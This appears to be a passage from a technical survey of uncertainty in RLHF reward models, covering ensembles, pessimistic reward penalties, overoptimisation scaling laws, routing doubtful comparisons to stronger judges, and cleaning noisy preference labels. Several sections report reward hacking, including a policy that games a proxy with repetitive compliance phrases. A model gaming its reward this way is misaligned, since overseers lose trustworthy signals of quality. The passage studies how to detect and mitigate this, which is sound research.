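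Repetition matters more in some set-ups than in others. Dwaracherla, Asghari and their colleagues chose one pair for each prompt, so each batch automatically covered many prompts. Melo and colleagues chose from a pool with six or seven comparisons per prompt, so an ensemble could select the same prompt repeatedly.

The source of the labels may also explain some of the difference. The two largest savings both come from simulated raters with a single, consistent reward function. Real raters have different tastes and make mistakes that no Bradley-Terry model describes, which may be why choosing queries didn't help when Zhou and Biyik used crowd workers. Melo and colleagues found a saving with human labels, but on familiar data it was much smaller than tenfold.

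None of the four experiments compares an ensemble, under the same online training and human raters, with a rule that picks dissimilar responses, so a developer can't tell how much of the saving requires a posterior and how much would come from fresh responses and varied pairs.

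## Lowering the reward where it is uncertain

Researchers usually recommend training a policy to avoid responses with uncertain scores, even though developers look for such responses when choosing comparisons to label. This approach, called pessimism, subtracts from each score an amount that grows with its uncertainty, so the policy gains less from responses on which the reward model has little evidence. It is meant to prevent overoptimisation, where the policy's score under the reward model keeps rising while its real quality falls.

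### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold reward model

Studying overoptimisation with people is expensive, because every stage of training needs thousands of new judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a gold reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters whose scores they treated as the true quality of a response. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs and optimised a policy against each proxy. At every stage they could compare the proxy's score with the gold score.

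The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, this divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The gold score $R$ followed a different curve for each way of optimising:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

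where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each curve. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Under this formula, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. If the peak came at 100 responses, the whole gain would disappear only at about five million.

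Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted preferences little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but overoptimised by about the same amount.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits the win rates, as judged by GPT-4, of policies trained with DPO and similar methods.

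Gao and colleagues point out that if quality were normally distributed and the proxy's errors were independent normal noise, selecting for a higher proxy score would always raise the expected gold score, despite the optimizer's curse. Since the gold score instead falls, the errors must be different on the responses that optimisation finds. Pessimism helps only if the estimated uncertainty is also higher on those responses.

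### Rules for combining the members' scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning the scores of an ensemble into one reward:

- The mean of the members' scores, which ignores disagreement.
- The minimum, which is safe if at least one member does not overrate the response.
- The mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

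Suppose ten members score two responses to the same prompt. Eight give response A a score of 2 and two give it −2. All ten give response B a score of 1.

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.20 | 1 | A |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 0.94 | 1 | B |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | −0.08 | 1 | B |
| Minimum | −2 | 1 | B |

B is the better choice if the two low scores reflect a real fault in A. If those two members are wrong, pessimism has led the developer to choose the worse response.

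### One formula behind the rules

Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules follow from a single formula. Let $p$ be the posterior distribution of a response's reward. Imagine an adversary who can replace $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward as low as possible, but who pays a KL cost for departing from $p$. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

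$$\tilde r = \min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}$$

For an ensemble, $p$ gives each member's score $r_i$ the weight $p_i = 1/K$. Setting the derivative with respect to each $Q_i$ to zero, while keeping the total weight at one, gives

$$Q_i = \frac{p_i\,e^{-r_i/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_i p_i\,e^{-r_i/\beta}$$

The adversary therefore shifts weight towards the members with the lowest scores. Taking logarithms gives $\log(Q_i/p_i) = -r_i/\beta - \log Z$, so the KL cost equals $-\mathbb{E}_Q[r] - \beta\log Z$. The expected reward cancels and leaves

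$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything and the formula gives the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it gives the minimum. If the posterior is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expectation is $e^{-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/2\beta^2}$, and the effective reward is

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

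This is the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

Ordinary expected reward would use only $\mu$, even with a KL penalty on the policy. The variance term comes from the adversary, not from Bayes' rule. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic counterpart, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, by treating $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a response is optimal and averaging it over the posterior. This version raises uncertain scores, and at $\beta = 1$ it gives A a score of 1.78. A developer therefore needs a separate reason to be pessimistic, such as losses that matter more than gains, or a suspicion that the posterior is too favourable to the responses the policy is moving toward.

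The table shows the effective reward of A. B scores 1 throughout, because its members agree.

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

Under the exact formula, A ranks above B only when $\beta$ is above about 7. At $\beta = 1$, the adversary puts 93% of the weight on the two low scores. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often and the KL penalty is also 1, a policy trained on the mean chooses A over B 55% of the time, while one trained on the exact formula does so 19% of the time.

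At $\beta = 0.25$ the Gaussian formula gives −3.92, although no member scores A below −2. The formula can also rank a response below a rival even when no member scores the rival higher. Suppose half the members score a response 2 and half score it 10, while all of them score the rival 2. The response's mean is 6 and its variance is 16, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the Gaussian formula gives it −2, below the rival's 2. The exact formula with the matching $\beta = 1$ gives it 2.69, which ranks it above the rival.

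Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian formula for small ensembles, because it is hard to infer the rest of the distribution's shape from a few scores. A simple safeguard would be to keep the penalty from lowering any score below that of the lowest-scoring ensemble member.

They also use the same $\beta$ for the adversary and for the KL penalty on the policy, which leaves no $\lambda$ to tune, though they acknowledge that the two serve different purposes and need not be equal. Setting them equal seems to penalize uncertainty far too harshly at typical KL penalties. In reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues got good results with a KL penalty of 0.01, which would imply $\lambda = 50$, whereas they used $\lambda = 0.1$ in one such experiment. At $\lambda = 50$, a standard deviation of only 0.2 between members would lower a response's reward by two points.

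### The first test with ensembles

Coste and colleagues were the first to study ensembles as a remedy for overoptimisation in language models. They followed Gao's set-up with open models, using a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a gold model with 7 billion, and proxies that mostly had 44 million. Each ensemble had five members, fine-tuned from the same pretrained network with different random seeds. Because human raters often disagree, the researchers also repeated the experiment with 25% of the labels wrong.

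In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three rules did better than a single reward model. Their final gold scores were up to about 30% higher with clean labels and 75% higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting by the mean still led to overoptimisation, but selecting by the minimum or the variance rule did not.

These percentages probably overstate the value of pessimism. They compare results at the largest n, where a single reward model may be well past its peak, so a developer could recover some of the difference by sampling fewer responses. Taking the mean, which isn't pessimistic, also achieved much of the gain. In the later experiments with 25 reward models from five pretraining runs, the mean again usually did about as well as rules that penalise disagreement.

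The case for pessimism is stronger in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which greatly reduced the final gold score.

The members' disagreement during training helps explain why. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% under the variance rule. A policy trained on the mean alone therefore moves towards responses on which the members disagree, as the argument for pessimism assumes.

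Four members worked about as well as five, and most values of $\lambda$ gave similar results.

### A penalty from one network's posterior

Yang and colleagues tested pessimism with their Laplace approximation over adapter weights, which needs only one trained reward model. Their policy and gold model were the same sizes as those of Coste's group, and their proxy had 70 million parameters. They sampled 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts and subtracted a multiple of either the standard deviation or the variance from each score.

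With the point estimate, the gold score eventually fell as the number of responses grew. Both penalties did considerably better, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better for smaller numbers of responses. The penalty on the selected responses also grew with the number sampled, so larger searches did find responses with more uncertain scores.

One of their examples shows the kind of response a penalty needs to catch. A policy trained for a long time with reinforcement learning, without such a penalty, was asked to name a company that gives back to its community. It repeated phrases about ensuring compliance, integrity and quality at length. The proxy scored this answer 7.1, and the gold model scored it −0.9.

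An ordinary ensemble also did much better than the single point estimate, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble helped further. However, the combined penalty treats the members' errors as independent, so it divides their average variance by the number of members. It leaves out the disagreement between the members' scores, which is the only measure of uncertainty in Coste's variance rule. A penalty that included both the members' variances and their disagreement might do better.

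### Making uncertain changes more expensive

Instead of lowering the score, a developer can charge the policy more for changing the probability of an uncertain response. Banerjee and colleagues do this by multiplying the KL penalty by the variance of each score, so that the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\bar r(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

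They describe the best policy as one that favours a high ratio of reward to variance. Taken literally, that ratio depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If two responses both score 2, with variances of 1 and 4, the ratio favours the more certain one. If we subtract 4 from every score, both responses score −2 and the ratio favours the less certain one. This dependence disappears if we solve the problem with the constraint that the probabilities add up to one, because the exponent then contains $(\bar r - \nu)/\sigma^2$, where $\nu$ is a threshold that shifts by the same amount as the scores.

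The researchers trained 80 policies with the ordinary penalty and 80 with the weighted one, starting from the small language model GPT-2 and using an ensemble of ten reward models. They then evaluated the results with a larger reward model.

| | Ordinary penalty | Variance-weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance between policies | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Estimated risk of doing no better than the starting policy | 29% | 5% |

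The difference in average reward is not statistically significant, so the method made training more reliable without improving the typical policy. This could still help a developer who can do only one training run.

Some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty overall. The ordinary version multiplies the log ratio by 1, and the new version multiplies it by the variance, which averaged more than 4 for this group's ensemble on benchmark responses. A uniformly stronger KL penalty would also keep the 80 policies closer together.

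Six further experiments used larger policies and took the reward from prompted language models. The estimated risk fell in all of them, with the smallest drop from 29% to 24% and the largest from 36% to 7%. Each prompted model gave a range of scores, the policy trained on a random draw from that range, and the researchers defined the true reward as the midpoint. These tests are less realistic because a developer with such a range could train on the midpoint instead.

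### Mixing the lowest score with the most confident one

Using only the minimum tends to produce mediocre policies, according to Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*. They therefore mix it with a less cautious score. Their reward model has five heads on a shared backbone, and each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The head with the smallest standard deviation supplies the nominal reward, and the objective is

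$$w \times \text{nominal performance} + (1-w) \times \text{worst-case performance}$$

where the worst case is over the five heads. Setting $w = 1$ gives ordinary training on the nominal reward.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on 16 benchmarks, which mostly measure knowledge and reasoning. After 200 steps, accuracy was 1.0 points higher than with ordinary training for $w = 0.4$ and 1.4 points higher for $w = 0.6$. After 800 steps, the leads were 2.4 and 2.0 points. On some benchmarks, ordinary training made the model worse between steps 200 and 800. The gains are modest, and the benchmarks don't measure whether people preferred the answers.

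Yan and colleagues also compared training on the highest of the five scores with training on the lowest, which did better on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. They suggest that overrating a response does more damage than underrating one, because a prompt usually has several good answers. A policy that misses one good answer can still find another, but a policy given a high reward for a bad answer will produce more of it.

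Part of the benefit may come from a weaker reward signal. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced all the rewards with random numbers, which carry no information about quality. Training on the lowest of five random numbers harmed the model less than training on a single one, and training on a constant reward harmed it least. The lowest of five independent standard normal draws has a standard deviation of 0.67 instead of 1, so taking the minimum also weakens the reward signal. Shrinking the rewards or training more slowly might therefore give some of the same protection.

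### Asking whether an update would change direction

Many reinforcement learning algorithms sample several responses to a prompt and compare each response's score with the group's average. The update makes a response more likely if this difference, called the advantage, is positive, and less likely if it is negative. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that much reward hacking comes from advantages with the wrong sign, and it reduces the influence of advantages whose sign is easy to reverse.

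For a linear head, the smallest change in the head's weights that would reverse the sign of advantage $A_j$ has length

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|z_j - \bar z\|}$$

where $z_j$ is the response's feature vector and $\bar z$ is the average for the group. The method multiplies each advantage by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of change the developer wants to guard against. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 1, and their features lie at distances of 2 and 10 from the average. Their radii are then 0.5 and 0.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1, so the policy learns more slowly from the first response and moves away from the second.

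This requires only one reward model and almost no extra time, but it treats every direction in the head's weights as equally uncertain, whatever the training data contained. In the toy reward model with weights on correctness and length, the feature differences $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have the same norm, so the method assigns them the same uncertainty even though the comparisons covered only one kind of difference. A Laplace posterior would assign more uncertainty to the kind they didn't cover. The researchers chose to do without the training data because many developers use reward models whose data they don't have.

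They compared their method with ordinary training and with the variance rule. The table shows how often each policy's response beat a reference response, as judged by a larger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano.

| Task and policy | Starting policy | One reward model | Ensemble with variance rule | Sign-robust method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
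| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The sign-robust method clearly helped in some settings, especially with the smallest policy, and made little difference in others. On summaries with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a rival method that trains the reward model differently reached 78.3%. The researchers chose each method's settings by its win rate under the judge, which a developer without a gold model can't do.

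With an ensemble, the variance rule did worse than a single reward model in all four summary settings, and on instructions it roughly preserved the quality of the starting policy. Each ensemble had three members, all smaller than the single model so that the total size was similar. Coste's group used five members, each the same size as the single model, so part of the advantage they found may have come from the extra parameters. For the smallest policy, though, using larger members did not fix the ensemble's poor performance.

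### Good responses with uncertain scores

Pessimism can rule out responses that are probably better. Suppose a response has an expected score of 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and a familiar alternative is certain to score 1. If the posterior is right, the uncertain response is better with probability 0.84 and scores two points higher on average. With any $\lambda$ above 0.5, the familiar response still gets the higher penalized score.

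The loss may persist even if the developer keeps collecting labels. A pessimistic policy rarely produces responses whose reward is uncertain, so raters rarely see them and the uncertainty remains. Coste and colleagues fitted their reward models once, before training the policy, and left open whether ensembles help as much when developers keep updating the reward model with new labels.

Pessimism over the whole policy at once can also be too coarse. The sign-robust paper analyses an adversary who must choose a single change to the head's weights for all responses. The resulting correction pushes every response in the same direction, whether or not its own score is reliable, so the paper argues for judging each response separately.

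### Responses that every member overrates

Penalising disagreement does not correct errors that all the members share, and it can make their effect worse. Suppose every member gives response A a score of 1.2, but its true value is 0. The members' scores for response B have a mean of 1.5, which is its true value, and a variance of 1. Ranking by the mean correctly puts B first. With $\lambda = 0.5$, B's score falls to 1.0 and the policy prefers A.

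Afrin and Shihab work out how much damage the remaining error can do when a policy searches among $n$ responses. If the error of the ensemble's mean score behaves like Gaussian noise with variance $v$, the mean overrates the winner by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log n}$$

on average, apart from any constant error for the prompt. The true quality of the winner falls short of the best available response by at most twice that. For five members whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, $v$ is 0.6, and the limit on the overstatement grows from 2.35 for 100 responses to 3.36 for 12,500.

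Reward errors do more harm when the KL penalty's weight, $\beta$, is smaller. The best policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so overrating a response by one point makes it 2.7 times as likely relative to the others at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the loss from training on a wrong reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with $1/\beta$. They also prove that averaging more reward models drives this loss toward zero if the models' errors are unbiased, but that reward hacking persists if the models share errors.

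### Larger reward models and stronger KL penalties

A developer could instead spend the same effort on a larger reward model. In Coste's experiments, ensembles brought gains beyond those from size, even when the reward model was nearly as large as the policy. But ensembles compare less well with a single model when the total size is fixed, as the sign-robust paper's results for the variance rule and the earlier experiments with different pretraining seeds both show.

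A stronger KL penalty needs no extra models, but Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect as stopping training early. At any distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a KL penalty can keep the policy near the point where the gold score peaks, but can't make that peak higher.

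Pessimism might raise the peak gold score by steering the policy towards responses with more reliable scores. The sign-robust paper provides some evidence for this. On summaries with the smallest policy, the gold score under ordinary training peaked partway through and then declined, while the sign-robust method finished above that peak. Even stopping ordinary training at the ideal point would therefore not have matched it. With the KL penalty cut to 0.001, however, the gold score collapsed under both methods, so the sign-robust method still needed an adequate penalty.

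Staying close to the starting policy may not be safe in the long run either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models given more conservative training on a fixed dataset hacked the reward more during later online training. That training held the policy near its reference model rather than penalising uncertain scores, so the result counts against relying on a strong KL penalty more than against ensembles.

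More preference data reduces the need for any of these methods. The sign-robust method had its largest lead with 116,000 comparisons, the smallest dataset tested, and the lead narrowed as the dataset grew. Beyond a million comparisons, the reward model began to overfit, and the policies became worse with or without the correction.

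## Flagging doubtful scores and labels for checking

Pessimistic methods lower an uncertain score and continue training. A developer can also stop and have the score checked. Gleave and Irving hoped uncertainty estimates would allow this kind of quality control. In practice, developers use one of three procedures.

| Procedure | Input | Threshold | Action | Cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a score | Uncertainty of the score | The accuracy that accepted scores must reach | Leave the response out of training, or give no verdict | Losing good data, or training on a wrong score |
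| Routing a comparison | Epistemic uncertainty about which response is better | The number of checks the developer can afford | Ask a person or a stronger judge, and use that verdict | A wasted check, or a confident error that nobody looks at |
| Checking a label | The recorded label and the model's probability for it | A low probability for the recorded choice | Ask again, then keep, correct or drop the label | Deleting an unusual but correct label, or keeping a wrong one |

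### What checking half of the verdicts achieves

Suppose a reward model judges 1,000 comparisons, and a rule such as non-overlapping score intervals marks half of the verdicts as confident.

| Verdicts | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| Unconfident | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| All | 750 | 250 | 75% |

Accepting the model's judgments only on the more confident half of 1,000 comparisons raises accuracy from 75% to 90%. This leaves the other 500 undecided, including 300 that the model had right, and the 50 errors in the confident half go undetected.

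If a person judges the 500 unconfident comparisons and is right about 90% of them, the number of correct verdicts rises to 900. If the same person judged 500 random comparisons instead, it would be 825. A perfect judge of the unconfident comparisons would raise it to 950, and a judge who is right about only 60% of them would add nothing. These comparisons may be harder for the judge too, so the developer should measure the judge's accuracy on them rather than on ordinary ones.

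A perfect check would correct an error in 40% of the unconfident verdicts and 10% of the confident ones. Checking the unconfident half is therefore worthwhile if correcting an error is worth more than 2.5 checks, and checking the confident half as well is worthwhile if it is worth more than 10. A developer who can't check all the confident verdicts could check a random 100 of them, which would estimate their error rate to within about five percentage points.

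### Choosing a remedy

Epistemic uncertainty calls for more labels on similar comparisons, or for a judge who knows the subject better.

If the raters are divided, a stronger judge can only pick one response or declare a tie. Adding more raters would at least show how divided they are. When 60% of people prefer the first response, a single vote favors the second 40% of the time, the majority of five votes favors it 32% of the time, and the majority of 25 votes favors it 15% of the time. A clearer rubric may help more if raters disagree because some reward accuracy and others tone.

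A developer needs response pairs labelled by several people to test whether a reward model detects disagreement among annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compares how strongly reward models favour the chosen response at different levels of agreement.

A label that contradicts a model's confident prediction should be rechecked, because collecting more labels for other examples would not show whether this one is wrong.

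### Withholding scores from training

The distinction between the spread of the labels and uncertainty about the parameters matters less when one only has to decide whether to use a score. Lou and colleagues argue that high uncertainty of either kind makes a score unreliable, so they filter on both. They measure the spread of the labels by the variance that a single model outputs, and uncertainty about the parameters by the largest gap between the scores of any two members of their three-model ensemble.

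On about 2,000 held-out prompts, both uncertainty measures worked as filters, because scores with low uncertainty were more accurate. Both measures were also higher on multiplication problems, which stood in for unfamiliar input. But the answers to the three problems printed in the paper are all correct, so a filter would have withheld scores from good responses that a calculator could have verified.

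The filter also improved training. In each round of one experiment, the policy generated several responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the reward model ranked them. The policy then trained by DPO on the half of the resulting pairs with the lowest uncertainty. Training on all the pairs made the policy worse, but training on the filtered pairs produced a better policy than using the reward model recommended for that setup.

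In reinforcement learning, Lou and colleagues penalised responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. The trained policy beat its starting model 60.2% of the time without the penalty and more often with it. The loosest of the three thresholds worked best, apparently because the stricter ones left too few usable responses. These training experiments used a single model's variance, so they support filtering on predicted label spread but provide little evidence about parameter uncertainty.

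They also could not filter with their most accurate model, because its training method reduces the predicted variance for every input until the variance contains little information about the ratings. They therefore used a version that scored 91.7 on RewardBench, compared with 92.9 for the most accurate model.

A threshold chosen by trial doesn't guarantee anything about the verdicts that pass. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) offers a guarantee for language models that act as judges. The developer chooses a tolerated error rate $\alpha$ and uses human labels to find a confidence threshold $\lambda$ for which

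$$P(\text{judge agrees with human} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha$$

except with a small probability $\delta$ that the developer also chooses. In the example, 50 errors in 500 confident verdicts put the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate at about 12.5%. The developer could promise 87% agreement but not 90%. A stricter threshold would allow a stronger promise about fewer comparisons. As with conformal intervals, the promise can fail once a policy in training starts to produce responses unlike those in the calibration set.

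In simulations, *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) found that when an LLM judge had to pick the best of several responses, its confidence became a less reliable sign of human agreement as the number of responses grew. The paper splits the decision into two stages to restore the link between confidence and agreement. The guarantees for the two stages multiply, so 95% for each gives about 90% overall.

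### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test of routing in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 human comparisons. The model takes both responses as input and predicts the gap between their scores, which avoids the arbitrary constants that can inflate disagreement between ordinary reward models.

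Its uncertainty estimate is close to the Laplace approximation for a linear head. The researchers pass the backbone's output through a fixed random layer to get features $\phi$, and compute

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

where the sum runs over the training comparisons, $p_i$ is the predicted preference, and $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are constants. The value of $u$ is near 1 for pairs like the training data and grows for unfamiliar ones. If it exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, decides the comparison. A win becomes a probability close to one, and a tie becomes 0.50. Xu and colleagues don't route pairs merely because the predicted preference is close to 0.50, since they expect a better judge to add little where human preferences are inherently random.

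They compared this rule with sending the same number of random pairs to the judge. RM-Bench, the harder of the two test sets, measures whether a reward model scores better content higher than more attractive style.

| Test set | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, chosen by uncertainty | Accuracy, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
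| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

The reward model alone scored 87.3% and 68.0%, and the judge alone scored 92.3% and 88.1%. Routing 42.5% of the RewardBench pairs to the judge therefore achieved 86% of the possible gain. It took 609 seconds, compared with 1,113 for judging every pair. Random routing took only 541 seconds because the judge took longer on the uncertain pairs.

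Uncertainty-based routing did not help everywhere. On RewardBench's safety questions, it reached 90.0%, while random routing at the highest rate reached 91.6%. The difference is small, but we would expect it if the reward model's uncertainty was low on many of the safety questions it got wrong.

The effect on a trained policy was modest. When the judge decided 18.3% of the comparisons during reinforcement learning, the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 28.1% without the judge to 29.8%. Sending a similar share of comparisons to the judge at random gave 28.5%. But sending 6.4% at random gave 26.5%, worse than using no judge, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

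Random routing is also a weak baseline. The experiment doesn't show whether routing the pairs with predictions closest to 0.50, which needs only an ordinary reward model, would have worked just as well.

Disagreement between judges can also trigger a check. To build a benchmark for AI agents, *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) had three language models score each attempt at a task from 1 to 5. A second review followed if the scores differed by two points or more, if the judges disagreed about a critical fault such as a safety violation, or if two attempts tied. The researchers discarded cases that remained ambiguous. Scores of 5, 5 and 3 would lead to a review, but three 5s would not, even if all three judges had missed the same fault.

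A developer can also search for doubtful comparisons instead of waiting for them. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* trains one policy to write responses that an ensemble will agree on, and a second to write rival responses that it will disagree on. A comparison becomes a candidate for checking if its variance would rank in the top few percent for ordinary responses. On new prompts, the trained policies produced more comparisons that passed this threshold and that the ensemble got wrong. Like any search for disagreement, this one would tend to miss errors that all the members share.

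### Uncertainty about the steps of a solution

A process reward model scores each step of a solution by the probability that continuing from there will lead to a correct answer. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (October 2026) combines several such scores while accounting for two kinds of error. The model may have learned too little from its training data, and the data may come from a stronger policy than the one now solving the problems, which makes the scores too high.

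The method weights each head on a shared backbone. Suppose three heads predict success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and two of four sampled continuations succeed. A head that predicts $r$ gives this result a likelihood proportional to $r^2(1-r)^2$, so equal starting weights become 0.10, 0.33 and 0.57. The weighted average prediction falls from 0.67 to 0.53. The method then multiplies each weight by $e^{-r/\beta}$, the same tilt towards low scores as in the adversarial formula for pessimism. With $\beta = 1$, the average falls to 0.46. New problems have no sampled continuations, so a small network learns to predict the likelihood-based weights.

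This reduced the average calibration error from 0.257 to 0.186 on four sets of problems with images. Using the new scores to choose the best of 16 solutions raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 56.5%. Leaving out either adjustment lowered accuracy on all four sets.

Combining the heads' predictions into one score makes the scores better but doesn't show which ones to check. A final score of 0.46 could come from heads that all predict about 0.46 or from heads that disagree widely. For quality control, a developer would also have to keep the spread of the predictions. Even the spread would not show that the training data came from a stronger policy, because every head learned from the same data. The developer could detect that by sampling new continuations from the current policy.

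### Labels that a confident model contradicts

If the 1,000 comparisons in the example already had human labels, the 50 confident errors would be easy to find, because they are the cases where the label contradicts a confident prediction. In some of these cases, the label might be wrong instead of the model. If 20 of the labels were wrong, the model would have been right in 470 of its 500 confident predictions.

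Bayes' rule shows how suspicious to be. Let $\eta$ be the share of labels that are the wrong way round, and $p$ the model's probability for the recorded choice. The probability that the label is correct is

$$w = \frac{(1-\eta)\,p}{(1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose a fraction $\eta = 0.1$ of labels are wrong and the model gives the recorded label probability $p = 0.05$. The probability $w$ that this label is correct is then 0.32, so the label is probably wrong. But if 0.05 is a point estimate, and three equally plausible parameter settings give 0.02, 0.05 and 0.83, the average is 0.30 and $w$ is 0.79. Averaging over a posterior can therefore stop a developer from blaming the rater for something the model has not learned. The probabilities should come from models that were not trained on the label being checked, since a large network can memorise a mistake.

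*RE-PO* (2025) uses a confidence of this kind to give suspect labels less weight. In one example, the prompt asked for a single category number. The response labeled as preferred gave the right number but then posed and answered a series of unrelated problems. The method gave that label a confidence of 0.037.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on finding wrong labels. The researchers trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. For each pair of answers, they computed the margin by which each model scored the recorded choice above the alternative, then averaged the ten margins. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. The researchers then had GPT-4 relabel a validation set.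 It agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest average margins, 54.4% of pairs with margins near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest.

The average margin was useful here for finding doubtful labels. Disagreement between the models would have been a poor substitute, because the standard deviation was high both for labels with strongly negative margins and for those with strongly positive ones. On a request for a singer's home address, where the recorded choice was a refusal, the margin averaged 9.16 with a standard deviation of 0.99. On a suspect label about how to study for a test, the margin averaged −5.86 with a standard deviation of 0.75. A rule that flagged the largest disagreement would have sent the refusal for checking before the suspect label.

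The number of flagged labels depends heavily on the dataset and the method. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a standard tool for finding label errors, in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. Nobody verified these flags. If 47.8% of SHP's labels were wrong, they would be only slightly more accurate than choosing between the two responses at random.

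A developer who can't recheck all the suspect labels has to remove or reverse them. Reversing helps only if more than half are wrong. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested both options with six public reward models, flagging a label when most of the models preferred the rejected response. They trained policies on the cleaned data and scored the policies with a separate reward model.

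| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged pairs removed | Flagged labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

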